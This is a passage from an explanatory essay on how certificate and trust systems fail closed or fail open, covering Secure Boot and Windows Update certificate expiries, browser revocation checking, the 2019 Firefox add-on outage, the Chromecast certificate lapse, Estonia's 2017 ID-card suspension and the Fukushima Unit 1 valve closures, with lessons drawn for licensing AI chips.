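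Some PCs failed anyway. Firmware that HP released in April 2026 stopped some of its business laptops and workstations from starting when they tried to apply the certificates, and made others repeatedly prompt for the BitLocker recovery key. HP later published corrected firmware. In July, Microsoft blocked a Secure Boot update on some devices where it was failing (Collins, 2026, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*).

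A successful update can also cause a failure months later. Once a PC has the new boot manager, it needs the 2023 certificate to start. If somebody resets the firmware to factory settings that the manufacturer never updated, the certificate disappears and Secure Boot blocks Windows. The owner then has to restore the certificate from a specially prepared USB stick and, if nobody made the stick in advance, needs another working computer to make it.

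So only the PCs on which somebody was replacing the keys stopped running. A failed update does immediate, visible harm, while the harm from a revocation list that can no longer be updated may never be noticed, which makes it tempting to put off replacing keys. Microsoft went ahead with the replacement for the expiry, which had a fixed date, but has so far put off the BlackLotus revocation, for which it can set its own date.

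### Windows Update in 2027

Another set of certificates, which Windows uses to confirm that it has reached a genuine Windows Update server, expires on 17 May and 19 June 2027. This time, PCs without replacement certificates will no longer connect to Windows Update and will lose every kind of update from it, not just those for startup software, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026).

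Failing closed makes sense here, because a PC that accepted updates from an unverified server might install malware. The PC keeps running. But most PCs would get the new certificates through Windows Update, so the expiry blocks the easiest way to fix the problem.

Most owners shouldn't notice the change. Windows 11 version 25H2 and later need no action, and version 24H2 needs only the September 2025 update or later. Other supported versions need the July 2026 update or later. Unsupported versions will lose the service. Organisations that distribute updates through Microsoft's Windows Server Update Services are not affected, and anyone else with a supported version can download the necessary update from Microsoft's catalogue and install it manually.

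If a company switched off a spare Windows Server 2022 machine in spring 2026, before it had received either set of certificates, and turned it on again in July 2027, the machine would start normally, because the firmware ignores the expiry dates of Secure Boot certificates. But it couldn't reach Windows Update, and its revocation list would stay as it was in 2026 until an administrator installed the missing updates by hand.

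## Browsers that ignore failed checks and add-ons that stopped

A PC's firmware ignores the expiry dates on Secure Boot certificates. Web browsers enforce expiry dates, but for years most of them still loaded a page if they checked whether the website's certificate had been revoked and got no answer. Firefox was much stricter with add-ons, the small programs that users install to extend the browser. It disabled any add-on whose signature it couldn't verify, and in May 2019 almost all Firefox add-ons stopped working.

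### Asking whether a certificate is still good

A website's certificate links its name to its public key, so a browser connecting to a bank can check that it has reached the bank. In April 2014, many website owners learned that a bug in OpenSSL, a common encryption program, might have exposed their private keys. They switched to new keys, but the old certificates were still valid. Anyone who had copied an old key could impersonate the site until the old certificate expired, unless browsers detected that it had been revoked.

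Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue these certificates, ran servers to answer that question. The browser found the server's address in the certificate and sent a query using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The server replied with a signed statement that the certificate was good or revoked, and the statement stayed valid for a few days.

Sometimes a browser asked whether a certificate had been revoked and got no reply. Browser engineers call it hard-fail if the browser then rejects the certificate, and soft-fail if it accepts it. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, wrote on his blog, ImperialViolet, that everyone used soft-fail, and he gave the reasons in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Connections sometimes drop for no particular reason. A hotel's Wi-Fi may require guests to log in on a secure page while blocking every other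 server, including the one that could confirm the page's certificate is still valid. And under hard-fail, anyone who knocked out an authority's server would take down all the websites that depended on it.

Suppose a million websites have certificates from one authority, and its server goes down for an afternoon. With hard-fail, a browser would refuse to load any of those sites unless it already had a recent answer from the server. A very slow server would do the same damage, because browsers eventually stop waiting. Attackers who couldn't bring down a well-defended bank could attack the authority's server instead. Langley was unsure whether the authorities could afford to defend themselves.

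### A check that the attacker can block

Soft-fail avoids these problems, but Langley argued that it also makes the check useless. To impersonate a website with a stolen key, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or controlling the cables into a country. Someone in that position can also block the revocation query, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it works only when nobody is attacking.

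Some attackers can redirect a website's traffic without controlling the victim's connection to the authority. Langley gave two reasons to doubt that revocation checks would stop them. The attacker could save a signed "good" answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate, and victims usually notice a hijacking before such an answer expires. The attacker could also get a new certificate, because authorities confirm ownership by sending an email or looking for a special page on the site. Hijackers got new certificates in autumn 2026, according to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026). They broke into the registries that run the .gh, .sl and .as domains and got certificates for several Google addresses, apparently without any mistake by the issuing authorities.

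Langley made an exception for signed programs. Someone who emails malware to a victim usually can't block the victim's internet connection, so even a soft-fail check would catch many revoked programs. The owner of a governance chip, by contrast, may be the attacker and controls all of the chip's connections.

The queries also had drawbacks when nobody was attacking. Langley reported that a successful query typically took about 300 milliseconds but averaged nearly a second, and revealed to the authority which websites a person was visiting. By 2014 Chrome had stopped making most of these queries by default.

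### Lists that arrive before the attack

Chrome replaced online checks with a list of revoked certificates sent to the browser in advance. Google compiles the list, called a CRLSet, and delivers it through Chrome's update system, so the browser doesn't have to query a server when it connects to a website. To defeat this, an attacker has to block the victim's updates continuously from the moment of the revocation. Someone running a fake hotspot in a café can't block an update that reached the victim's laptop at home the night before.

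The list was far from complete. GRC, a software company, complained that Chrome still trusted almost all of more than two million revoked certificates. Langley called this a straw man in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), because he had presented the list mainly as a way to respond to emergencies. He had hoped that authorities would identify the revocations that mattered, such as those for stolen keys, but most never did. The security researcher Scott Helme estimated that a browser would need 2 to 3 gigabytes to store every authority's full list. Firefox has since adopted CRLite, a compressed version that Helme discusses as a possible solution.

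CRLSets worked well in the 2026 hijackings. Google immediately blocked the false certificates for its own sites, then searched public logs of newly issued certificates and blocked those the hijackers had obtained for other organisations.

A browser that never receives the list keeps running, so this method also fails open, which is reasonable for people who want the protection.

As browsers stopped making OCSP checks, certificate authorities had less reason to support them. In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason.

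Let's Encrypt stopped putting the server's address in new certificates more than 90 days before the shutdown, so every certificate that contained the address had expired by the time the server went off. This meant that even software that required an answer would not try to contact the dead server. Google Trust Services postponed the end of its own service to May 2026 because some customers still depended on it (*October 2025*, 2025).

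### From revocation to renewal

Langley thought the best long-term answer might be certificates that last only a few days. A stolen key would then soon become useless even if no one revoked the certificate, because a thief could not renew it without also controlling the website.

Browsers reject expired certificates, so this approach fails closed, but it relies on a different connection from OCSP. With OCSP, a visitor's browser had to reach the authority while the page was loading, whereas a website's owner can renew days ahead, over a connection that an attacker in a café can't interfere with, and try again if the first attempt fails.

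The risk is that the owner doesn't renew in time. Let's Encrypt is moving to 45-day certificates, which affects 700 million websites, and recommends that owners use a monitoring service, according to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*. An owner who renews a 45-day certificate every 30 days does so about 12 times a year and has 15 days to fix a failed attempt. Renewing a six-day certificate every three days means about 120 renewals a year and only three days to fix a failure. If the certificate authority went down for four days, a third of the sites with six-day certificates would become unreachable, but none of those with 45-day certificates would. The same trade-off applies to the length of AI chip licences.

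A website can also keep serving its old certificate after a successful renewal. 12happy's *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells monitoring, explains that many web servers read their certificate only when they start or reload, so the new one has no effect until then. A separate copy of the certificate on another machine can cause the same problem.

This may have happened to British Airways. On 30 November 2026, users of the forum Hacker News discussed a report that the airline's in-flight Wi-Fi had failed because of an expired certificate. One user checked the address from the ground, found a certificate issued on 25 October, and guessed that nobody had reloaded the server. Others suspected a server on board the aircraft. The cause is unknown, but an AI data centre could make either mistake with its licences. A monitor that checked only whether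 the authoriser had issued new licences would not detect the problem.

Short lifetimes do make planned changes easier. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, on 15 March 2027. Site owners were given about 100 days to act before visitors to any site that still depends on such a key see a full-page warning. A site that renews its certificate every month should get a suitable one without extra work if its authority has switched keys, but the owner of a one-year certificate may have to replace it early.

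### The weekend Firefox add-ons stopped

Mozilla has required Firefox add-ons to be signed since 2015 because malicious ones had become a serious problem. By 2019 there were more than 15,000 add-ons. Eric Rescorla, Firefox's chief technology officer, described the trust chain in *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019). The browser has a built-in root certificate, whose private key Mozilla keeps offline in a hardware security module. Every few years the root signs an intermediate certificate, which then signs a separate certificate for each add-on.

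Nearly all Firefox add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on Saturday 4 May 2019. Between 40% and 50% of Firefox users had add-ons, according to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*.

Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that the Mozilla team running the signing system knew the certificate was about to expire, and that somebody had already generated a replacement. But the team believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates on signing certificates. This was true only of individual add-ons' certificates, whose dates engineers had stopped Firefox from checking after an earlier outage. A shared software library still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. The testers had never run Firefox with the clock set to a future date, which would have revealed the problem.

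| California time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 3 May, about 6 p.m. | The certificate expired and Mozilla learned of the problem |
| About midnight | Mozilla sent out a temporary fix that postponed the signature checks |
| Saturday 4 May, 2:44 a.m. | Mozilla began sending out a new certificate |
| Saturday morning and afternoon | Most users received it |
| Within 48 hours | Mozilla released corrected versions of Firefox |
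| 24 May | Mozilla released the last fix |

Firefox checked add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, which created an accidental grace period. The temporary fix reached browsers about 6 to 12 hours after the certificate expired, because they looked for such fixes every six hours. If all the browsers were online and their add-on checks were spread evenly, about 38% would have lost their add-ons before the fix arrived. If Firefox had checked continuously, every add-on signed under that certificate would have stopped at once.

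### A repair that needed a signature

Signing all 15,000 add-ons again would have taken too long, and users would have had to manually update any add-ons from outside Mozilla's site. Mozilla instead made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one but a later expiry date. Because the key was the same, the signatures on the add-ons' certificates were still valid. Firefox checks an add-on by looking for any chain of certificates that leads to the root, so it would skip the expired certificate and use the new one.

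Mozilla sent the new certificate to people's browsers in a special add-on, which also made Firefox check all add-ons again. Mozilla had signed this add-on with the new certificate, so Firefox accepted it even though it was rejecting others.

The repair could avoid the expired intermediate, but it still depended on the root. If the root had expired too, Firefox would have rejected the repair, and Mozilla would have had to rely on new versions of the browser. The root's security also slowed the work, because an engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the key. The first few certificates weren't quite right, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla had also switched off its signing system when the outage began, so the engineers needed a workaround to sign the repair.

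Mozilla sent the fix through Studies, a system built for experiments, because browsers checked it every six hours, compared with every 12 for the main alternative. But the fix didn't reach anyone who had turned off either studies or the collection of usage data, including Rescorla. It also didn't reach Firefox on Android, very old versions, or computers on networks that intercept encrypted traffic. Some users turned on data collection just to get the fix, and Mozilla later deleted a week's worth of usage data it had collected from all desktop users.

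Mozilla kept releasing fixes for three weeks. Its *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) counts eight versions of the special add-on and six new releases of Firefox. Some fixes were for older versions of the browser, and others corrected mistakes in earlier fixes that the engineers had tested in a hurry. Some users permanently lost data stored by their add-ons.

Mozilla decided to list everything in Firefox that could expire, and to build a fast update channel that didn't depend on data collection. Saint-Andre and Miller also recommended testing with clocks set forward. Mooney wanted Mozilla to investigate a "big red button" that could send a fix to everybody.

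Such a button would be dangerous on governance chips if it could install any software, because whoever stole it could halt or unlock every chip. Mozilla's new certificate suggests a safer design. Rescorla notes that it had no special privileges and got its authority entirely from the root's signature. A halted chip could likewise accept a replacement certificate from any source, even a stranger's memory stick, as long as the root had signed it. The chip would need to keep its signature checker running during a halt, and its designers would need a separate plan for losing the root.

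### When the root expired

Mozilla's root certificate expired on 14 March 2025. Firefox 128 and later versions already had a new one, so this expiry caused much less trouble. Four days earlier, Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned developers that add-ons would stop working in older versions. On 19 March, Mozilla reported a bug that also affected some older add-ons in updated browsers.

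People using old versions of Firefox lost their add-ons, and Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration* explains that their browsers would also stop receiving the lists of harmful add-ons and revoked website certificates. The expired root therefore made Firefox fail closed for add-ons and fail open for dangerous websites. Similarly, an expired Secure Boot key leaves a PC running without new revocations.

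Updating the browser fixed both problems, but not everyone could update immediately. A commenter on Mozilla's warning had several applications that ran only on Firefox 51, a version from 2017.

### Chromecasts that phones refused to recognise

Google had a similar failure in hardware five days before Mozilla's root expired. A Chromecast plugs into a television and plays videos that the owner picks on a phone. Before connecting, Google's apps check that the device is genuine, using a trust chain that includes an intermediate certificate. For the second-generation Chromecast, Google had made this certificate valid for only ten years, according to Android Authority. It expired on 9 March 2025, and the apps stopped connecting to those devices.

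The devices still worked. Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away* notes that unofficial apps such as VLC could play videos on them. It also reports that Tom Hebb, a software engineer who analysed the failure, estimated that a fix could take more than a month.

Google began sending out a fix after four days. It used much the same method as Mozilla, replacing the expired certificate with a new one that had the same key and was valid until 2045, according to CyberInsider. A Chromecast still connected to Wi-Fi could download the new firmware directly from Google, without going through the phone apps that had rejected it, so the broken trust chain did not block the repair.

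Owners who had reset their devices to factory settings were worse off. A reset Chromecast has to be set up again through the Google Home app before it can go online, and the app rejected it because of the expired certificate, so the device couldn't download the repair. Google told owners on 10 March not to reset their devices, but many had already tried that as a fix. Google had to change the app as well, and the new version didn't reach everyone until 20 March (Google, 2025).

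Some owners got around the problem by setting their phone's date back to before 9 March. A governance chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

Setup depended on the app again in 2026, when an update stopped some people from setting up older Chromecasts. *Google finally brings some relief to older Chromecast owners* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google fixed the problem after several weeks. The cause isn't public.

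Restarting one of Petrie's AI chips during a licensing outage would be a similar mistake to factory resetting a Chromecast. Unlike a reset Chromecast, though, the chip would still accept a new licence once the authoriser could sign one.

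## Estonia's flawed identity cards in 2017

In 2017 Estonia's government learned that an outsider could work out the keys on about 750,000 identity cards whose certificates were still in date. This was the reverse of the Firefox and Chromecast failures, where the certificates had expired but the keys were still sound. The government let the cards keep working for two months, then suspended them all in one night.

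An Estonian identity card is a photo ID with a chip that holds two private keys, one for logging in to websites and one for signing documents. Each key has its own certificate, and the software checks online that the certificate is still valid before accepting a signature. Estonia's 1.3 million people used the card for nearly 5,000 public and private services. Paper was no longer an acceptable substitute for most of these services, according to *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a summary of the official review by the Estonian Information System Authority, which runs the card's software.

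### A shortcut in the chip

The cards used RSA, a common kind of digital signature. To make an RSA key, the chip picks two very large prime numbers, keeps them secret and multiplies them. The product goes into the public key. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the two primes from the product.

Finding large primes is slow on an identity card's small chip. Infineon, which made the chip, supplied a software library that saved time by building the primes to a pattern. This left far fewer possible primes than there should have been, so an attacker could derive the private key from the public one with much less computation and without physical access to the card.

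*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, described the flaw in October 2017. The flaw is known as ROCA, after the paper's title, and its official number is CVE-2017-15361. The paper estimated that computing one private key of the length Estonia used would cost at most $40,305 in rented computing, and half that on average. Someone who already owned enough computers would pay at most $944 for electricity.

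Infineon's library had been in use since at least 2012, in products that had passed international security certification. The Estonian agency estimates that a billion or more chips were affected worldwide. They included the security chips that help some laptops check their startup software, and 10 of the 41 laptops that Nemec and colleagues tested produced weak keys. On many smart cards the faulty code sits in memory that nobody can rewrite once the card is in use.

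### Two months of running

The researchers warned Estonia on 30 August 2017. The official review criticizes the usual sources, including the vendors, for not having done so. The government told the public about the vulnerability on 5 September. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) reports that almost 750,000 cards were affected. Cards issued before 16 October 2014 had a different chip and were unaffected.

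Urve Palo, the minister responsible for information technology, said the risk was serious "but not enough to cancel the cards" (ERR News, *Potential security risk could affect 750,000 Estonian ID cards*, 2017). The police expected a fix to take about two months (Estonian World, *Possible security risk affects 750,000 Estonian ID-cards*). In the meantime, the government urged people to sign up for mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw.

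It also closed the public database of cardholders' keys, because an attacker needs the public key to begin. The University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022) points out that this did not strengthen the keys and only made it harder to collect targets. Nemec and colleagues had already looked up 130,152 randomly selected citizens in that database and found 71,417 weak keys, and anybody else could have done so before September. Closing it was still worthwhile, because it inconvenienced honest cardholders very little and an attacker who hadn't saved a copy now had to find each victim's key some other way.

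The harder decision was whether to allow online voting with the card in October's local elections. On 6 September the National Electoral Committee decided to allow it. The Conservative People's Party (EKRE) appealed and demanded paper ballots only, arguing that the flaw exposed the vote to manipulation (ERR News, *EKRE challenges electoral committee's decision to allow e-voting*).

The Supreme Court sided with the committee. According to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections*, it held that the committee had to cancel online voting only if an attack was sufficiently likely, and that an attack large enough to affect the results was unlikely because of the expense. If that changed, the committee would have to reconsider, and it could stop the online vote midway or annul the results and hold a repeat vote. A record 186,034 people voted online, 31.7% of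 the total, according to Cybernetica's *Record amount of i-votes given via updated internet voting software*.

The court's reasoning holds up fairly well for an election. At an average of $20,000 a key, forging 1,000 votes would have cost at least $20 million. In a small municipality, 50 votes might decide a close race, and forging those would have cost $1 million. That is still a lot to pay for a seat on a rural council, and the committee could have ordered a new vote.

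The cost of cracking the cards is much less reassuring for individuals. The Baltic Times' *Estonian Information System Authority advises to update ID-cards with security risk* (2017) repeats experts' September estimate that cracking every card would cost about 60 billion euros, which is roughly 750,000 cards times two keys each at $40,000 a key. But a thief who wants to empty one rich person's bank account, or a spy who wants one doctor's access to patient records, needs to crack only one card, and a leak of medical records can't be undone.

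### Why the government changed its mind

The researchers published a summary of their findings on 16 October, the day after the election. The police still saw no reason to suspend the certificates and planned to update the cards gradually between November and March, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017). The full paper came out on 30 October. On 2 November the Estonian government (2017) announced that it would block the certificates at midnight the next day.

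Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said there had been no known identity theft, but that according to a new assessment the threat "has become real". According to the government's statement, the flaw affected systems all over the world, and international cybercrime networks had become aware of it.

The computing had hardly become cheaper. Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair, mentions a later version of the attack that was 5% to 25% more efficient, which would take a few thousand dollars off the cost of breaking a key. But after publication, an attacker no longer had to find the flaw independently and needed only money and competent programmers.

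Officials had expected this. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), which analyses interviews with 41 experts who handled the case, describes a rush from early September to fix the cards before 30 October. So publication explains the timing of the suspension, but I doubt it would have been enough if halting had not also become far less disruptive.

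If Estonia had halted the cards in September, it would have had no ready way to restore them. Cybernetica estimated that designing, certifying and handing out new cards would take at least a year. The chip also happened to support elliptic-curve cryptography, which produces a different kind of signature that the flaw did not affect. Mobile-ID had switched to it years earlier, so most of the services that accept Estonian signatures were nearly ready for it.

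Estonia had also been able to update cards over the internet since March 2016, when it introduced the system to fix a minor formatting error in the certificates that would have made a future version of Chrome reject them. The 2017 update replaced part of the card's software, had the chip generate a new pair of keys, and obtained a certificate for them. According to the official review, Estonia would have been hit much harder without the spare cryptographic software on the card.

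Estonia's decision to suspend the cards' certificates before revoking them also mattered. Both steps stop a card from working online, but owners could still update a suspended card remotely, whereas they had to apply for a new card if theirs was revoked. According to the review, other countries with the same chip revoked their certificates. Estonia waited until 1 April 2018 to do so, which gave people almost five months to update their suspended cards.

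Mobile-ID and paper did less to make the suspension possible. About 520,000 people had used one of the suspended cards electronically that year, while mobile-ID had around 160,000 users, so at least two-thirds of the people affected didn't have it. Paper was no more practical in November than in September, but the two months of warning helped because the health service had used them to prepare for a shutdown.

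### The queue for repairs

By the night of 2 November, around 40,000 people had updated their cards, according to *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017), an AFP report. The system could serve about 1,000 people at once and 15,000 a day, so updating the cards of everyone who used them electronically would have taken about five weeks. The suspension therefore cut off most active users before they could have updated their cards.

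From 3 to 5 November, the government reserved updates for about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors, justice officials and registry staff. Everyone else had to wait until 6 November. By then, 120,000 cards had been updated in total, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* (2017).

| Date | Cards updated | Remotely | At police service points |
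|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2017 | 120,000 | 92,000 | 28,000 |
| 22 December 2017 | 352,000 | 268,000 | 84,000 |
| 31 March 2018 | 494,000 | 356,000 | 138,000 |

After the first rush, server capacity no longer limited the pace of updates. Between 6 November and 22 December people updated about 5,000 cards a day, a third of what the remote system alone could handle. Some owners were in no hurry, and about 120,000 of the suspended cards belonged to children.

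Owners could not use a suspended card to log in to a bank or any other online service, according to the Estonian bank LHV's *Important information for ID-card users* (2017). Any signature made with a suspended card was legally invalid. The health minister warned that hospitals might see disruptions for some weeks. The card still worked as a photo ID, as a travel document and for collecting prescriptions, none of which depended on the flawed keys.

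About 1,200 cards stopped working during the update and had to be exchanged, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017). At that rate, roughly one in 300, an operator with 100,000 AI chips worth $25,000 each would have to replace about 340, and each loss would cost far more than a plastic card.

By the deadline, people had updated 95% of the cards in electronic use, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). ERR News' *Nearly 300,000 ID card certificates not renewed by March 31 deadline* reports that 138,000 of the updates took place at police service points, so more than 70% were remote. The government then revoked the certificates on the nearly 300,000 cards that had not been updated. About 30,000 of those cards had been used electronically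 at least once.

The agency knows of no case in which anyone exploited the flaw. But abuse could have gone unnoticed, because a signature made with a computed key looks exactly like the owner's, and the cards had been in circulation for almost three years before the warning. The agency was also reporting on its own work. Arnis Paršovs, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the card's security at the University of Tartu, argues that Estonia does not investigate such incidents thoroughly enough and that similar ones have recurred. Still, large-scale abuse seems unlikely, because people who lost money or property to a forged signature would have had good reason to complain.

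### What a single root would take away

Estonia's identity system was closer to having a single root of trust than its range of alternatives suggests, because one company, SK ID Solutions, issued the certificates for the old cards, the flawed cards and mobile-ID. The company could repair the flawed cards because the weakness was at the bottom of the trust chain and the company's own keys were sound. Nemec and colleagues checked 173 root certificates that browsers trust and 1,869 certificates below them, and found no weak keys.

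An attacker had to pay to break each Estonian key separately, which is why the total came to 60 billion euros. If a root key of the same length had had this flaw, breaking it would have cost at most $40,000 and let the attacker issue certificates in anybody's name. Replacement certificates signed by that root would have been worthless, as new licences would be after the theft of an authoriser's key.

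Of Estonia's advantages, only the spare algorithm could carry over to a system with a single root key, because it is built into the device. The spare would need its own root key, with the public half already stored in every chip and the private half guarded separately from the first root's, because a chip can't safely accept a new root from a message signed by the broken one. The spare key could then sign an order that permanently retires the first. Designers would have to accept the risk that a thief who stole the spare key could sign the same order.

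Such a world would have no unaffected devices to fall back on. In Estonia, more than 500,000 cards with the older chip kept working, as did phones with mobile-ID, the computers on which engineers wrote the update, the servers that delivered it and the machines at the police counters. If all of these had trusted the same root as the cards, a suspension would have stopped the repair too. To prevent that, somebody would have to exempt the repair machines in advance, and an attacker would then target those machines first.

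Governments also can't count on two months' notice. Running the cards under partial restrictions worked for Estonia because the people who found the flaw told the government before publishing it. A criminal who found it would have kept quiet, and the government would have left the cards in use without knowing it needed to decide whether to restrict them.

Both Cybernetica and the official review recommended relying less on one kind of card. Online voters can now use an identity card, mobile-ID or an app called Smart-ID, according to Valimised.ee, the state's election website. Having these options gives better protection against another faulty chip, but all three still depended on SK ID Solutions in 2022, according to the University of Tartu.

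## Reactor valves that closed on power loss at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a circuit at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost power and within seconds closed valves in Unit 1's cooling system. Its designers had intended this response, but the reactor badly needed that cooling. Estonia's government, by contrast, had two months to decide whether to halt its identity cards.

The accident spread to three reactors and drove more than 140,000 people from their homes, according to INPO (2012), an American nuclear industry body. The valves were one cause among many, and investigators disagree about what they contributed.

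### Cooling without pumps

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying. If nothing removes the heat, the water around the fuel boils away and the fuel melts.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, A and B, to remove this heat. Each had a large tank of water outside the containment, the sealed vessel that holds in radioactive material. In this design, steam from the top of the reactor flows through tubes in the tank, condenses, and runs back to the bottom of the reactor as water. Heat and gravity drive the loop, so it needs no pump. The water in the tank gradually boils off into the air. According to the American Nuclear Society, the tanks in such systems last about eight hours before they need refilling.

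Each condenser had four motor-driven valves. Valves 1 and 4, inside the containment, ran on alternating current (AC) from the grid or the emergency generators. Valves 2 and 3, outside it, ran on direct current (DC), which batteries could also supply. Valve 3 normally stayed closed while the others stayed open, so operators could turn the cooling on and off with valve 3 alone.

### Why lost power looked like a burst pipe

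The condenser's pipes carried steam and water out of the containment and back. If one burst outside the containment, radioactive steam would escape and the reactor would lose water. Each pipe had a rupture detector, which compared the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend. A large difference meant steam was moving unusually fast, probably because it was rushing out of a break.

*Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, explains that a direct current normally flows through the detection circuit. When the detector finds a break, the current stops, and a second circuit signals all four of that condenser's valves to close. A loss of power also stops the current, so it produces the same signal.

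Closing the valves when the detector loses power is a reasonable way to protect the containment, since a dead battery can't leave a burst pipe open and undetected. But unlike an air brake, which stores its own compressed air, the valves needed electricity to reach their safe position. The DC valves took up to 15 seconds to close and the AC valves up to 20. The result therefore depended on the order in which seawater reached the electrical panels. If a motor lost power before the detector did, its valve stayed open. If the detector lost power first, the valve closed, or stopped partway if the motor lost power before it finished.

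### The afternoon and evening of 11 March

The earthquake struck at 14:46, and by 14:47 the reactor had shut down, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The times below come mainly from the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

| Time | What happened at Unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 14:52 | Both condensers started automatically |
| 15:03 | Operators stopped both |
| 15:17 to 15:34 | Operators ran condenser A three times, for about two minutes each, then closed valve 3A |
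| About 15:37 | The tsunami flooded the site, and the detectors' loss of power triggered the close signal |
| By about 15:50 | All AC and DC power had failed |
| 18:18 | Some indicator lamps came back on, and operators opened valves 2A and 3A |
| 18:25 | Operators closed valve 3A |
| 21:30 | Operators opened it again |

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), says that operators stopped the condensers at 15:03 because the reactor was cooling faster than the 55°C an hour their manual allowed. But several operators told NAIIC (2012), an independent commission chartered by Japan's parliament, that they had seen the pressure falling quickly and wanted to check for a leak. The Nuclear Regulation Authority couldn't examine their testimony because the parliamentary library refused to release it.

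TEPCO counted 24 people working in the control room shared by Units 1 and 2. According to its record of the day, the lights, indicator lamps and alarms faded out as the power failed, and nobody could tell whether the condenser's valves were open or closed.

Staff assumed that the condenser was still cooling the reactor. *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, part of the December 2011 interim report by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, argues that they had good reasons to doubt this. The reactor's water level appeared to be falling between 16:42 and 16:56. At about 17:50, staff who wanted to check the condenser found too much radiation near the reactor building to do so. Anyone who understood the fail-safe logic should also have suspected, as soon as the power failed, that the valves had closed. But nobody at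 the plant had years of experience with the condenser, and the training had been perfunctory.

At 18:18 the indicator lamps came back on and showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. The operators opened them and told the plant's emergency centre that the condenser might not be working. Their explanation was vague, and the centre apparently thought they were adjusting a condenser that had been running all along. TEPCO says the operators saw steam after opening the valves and closed 3A again when the steam stopped.

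The reactor's water gauge could also mislead operators. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the final report of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, explains that the gauge compared the water in the reactor with a column of water in a separate pipe. Once the core began to overheat, water in that pipe could evaporate, making the gauge read several metres too high.

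Saltzer and Schroeder defended refusing access by default because people quickly notice a mistaken refusal. At Unit 1, however, the power failure that triggered the signal to close the valves also put out the lamps that would have shown they had closed, and the mistaken closure lasted for hours.

### Where the investigations disagree

The government's committee concluded that the fail-safe logic closed the valves, though some of the inner ones may have lost power before they shut completely. The Diet's commission rejected this. It argued that AC power charges the batteries, so DC power should be available for as long as AC power is, and the detectors could not have lost power while the AC motors still had it.

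The Nuclear Regulation Authority found a flaw in that argument. A flooded panel cuts off the current even if the charger still works. The panel that supplied the detectors was in a basement room where TEPCO found water 30 to 40 centimetres deep. The panel for the circuit that sends the close signal was one floor up, in a room with no trace of flooding. The detectors could therefore have failed while that circuit and some of the motors still had power. The regulator could not establish the exact order of failures, but it worked out the likely positions of most of the valves.

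| Valves | Motor supply | Likely state after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 4A | AC | Unknown |
| 2A and 2B | DC | Closed by the fail-safe signal |
| 3A and 3B | DC | Already closed by operators |
| 1B and 4B | AC | Open, because their motors lost power first |

There is strong evidence that valves 2A and 2B closed on power loss. Both were open in the last data recorded before the blackout, and there is no record that operators closed them. But that evening the lamp for 2A showed that it was closed, and in 2013 inspectors found 2B closed.

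The best clue to how far valves 1A and 4A closed is the water level in condenser A's tank. Modern Power Systems reports that the tank was 65% full in October 2011, compared with a normal 80%, and that TEPCO concluded from this that the valves had not shut fully. The level had fallen by less than one percentage point before the blackout, so most of the missing water must have boiled off later. But the Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work after the tsunami. Both could be right, since a nearly closed valve lets a little steam through.

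The Diet's commission had another explanation for the condenser's poor performance that evening. Overheated fuel reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which could have collected in the condenser's tubes and blocked the flow. The regulator could not rule this out.

The commission also suspected that the earthquake had caused a small leak in the reactor's pipes, but the regulator found no sign of one in the data. A leak small enough to stay within the plant's operating limits would have released at most 2.3 of the 205 cubic metres of water in ten hours. The close signal indicated a burst pipe, but almost certainly no pipe had burst.

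### How much the closure mattered

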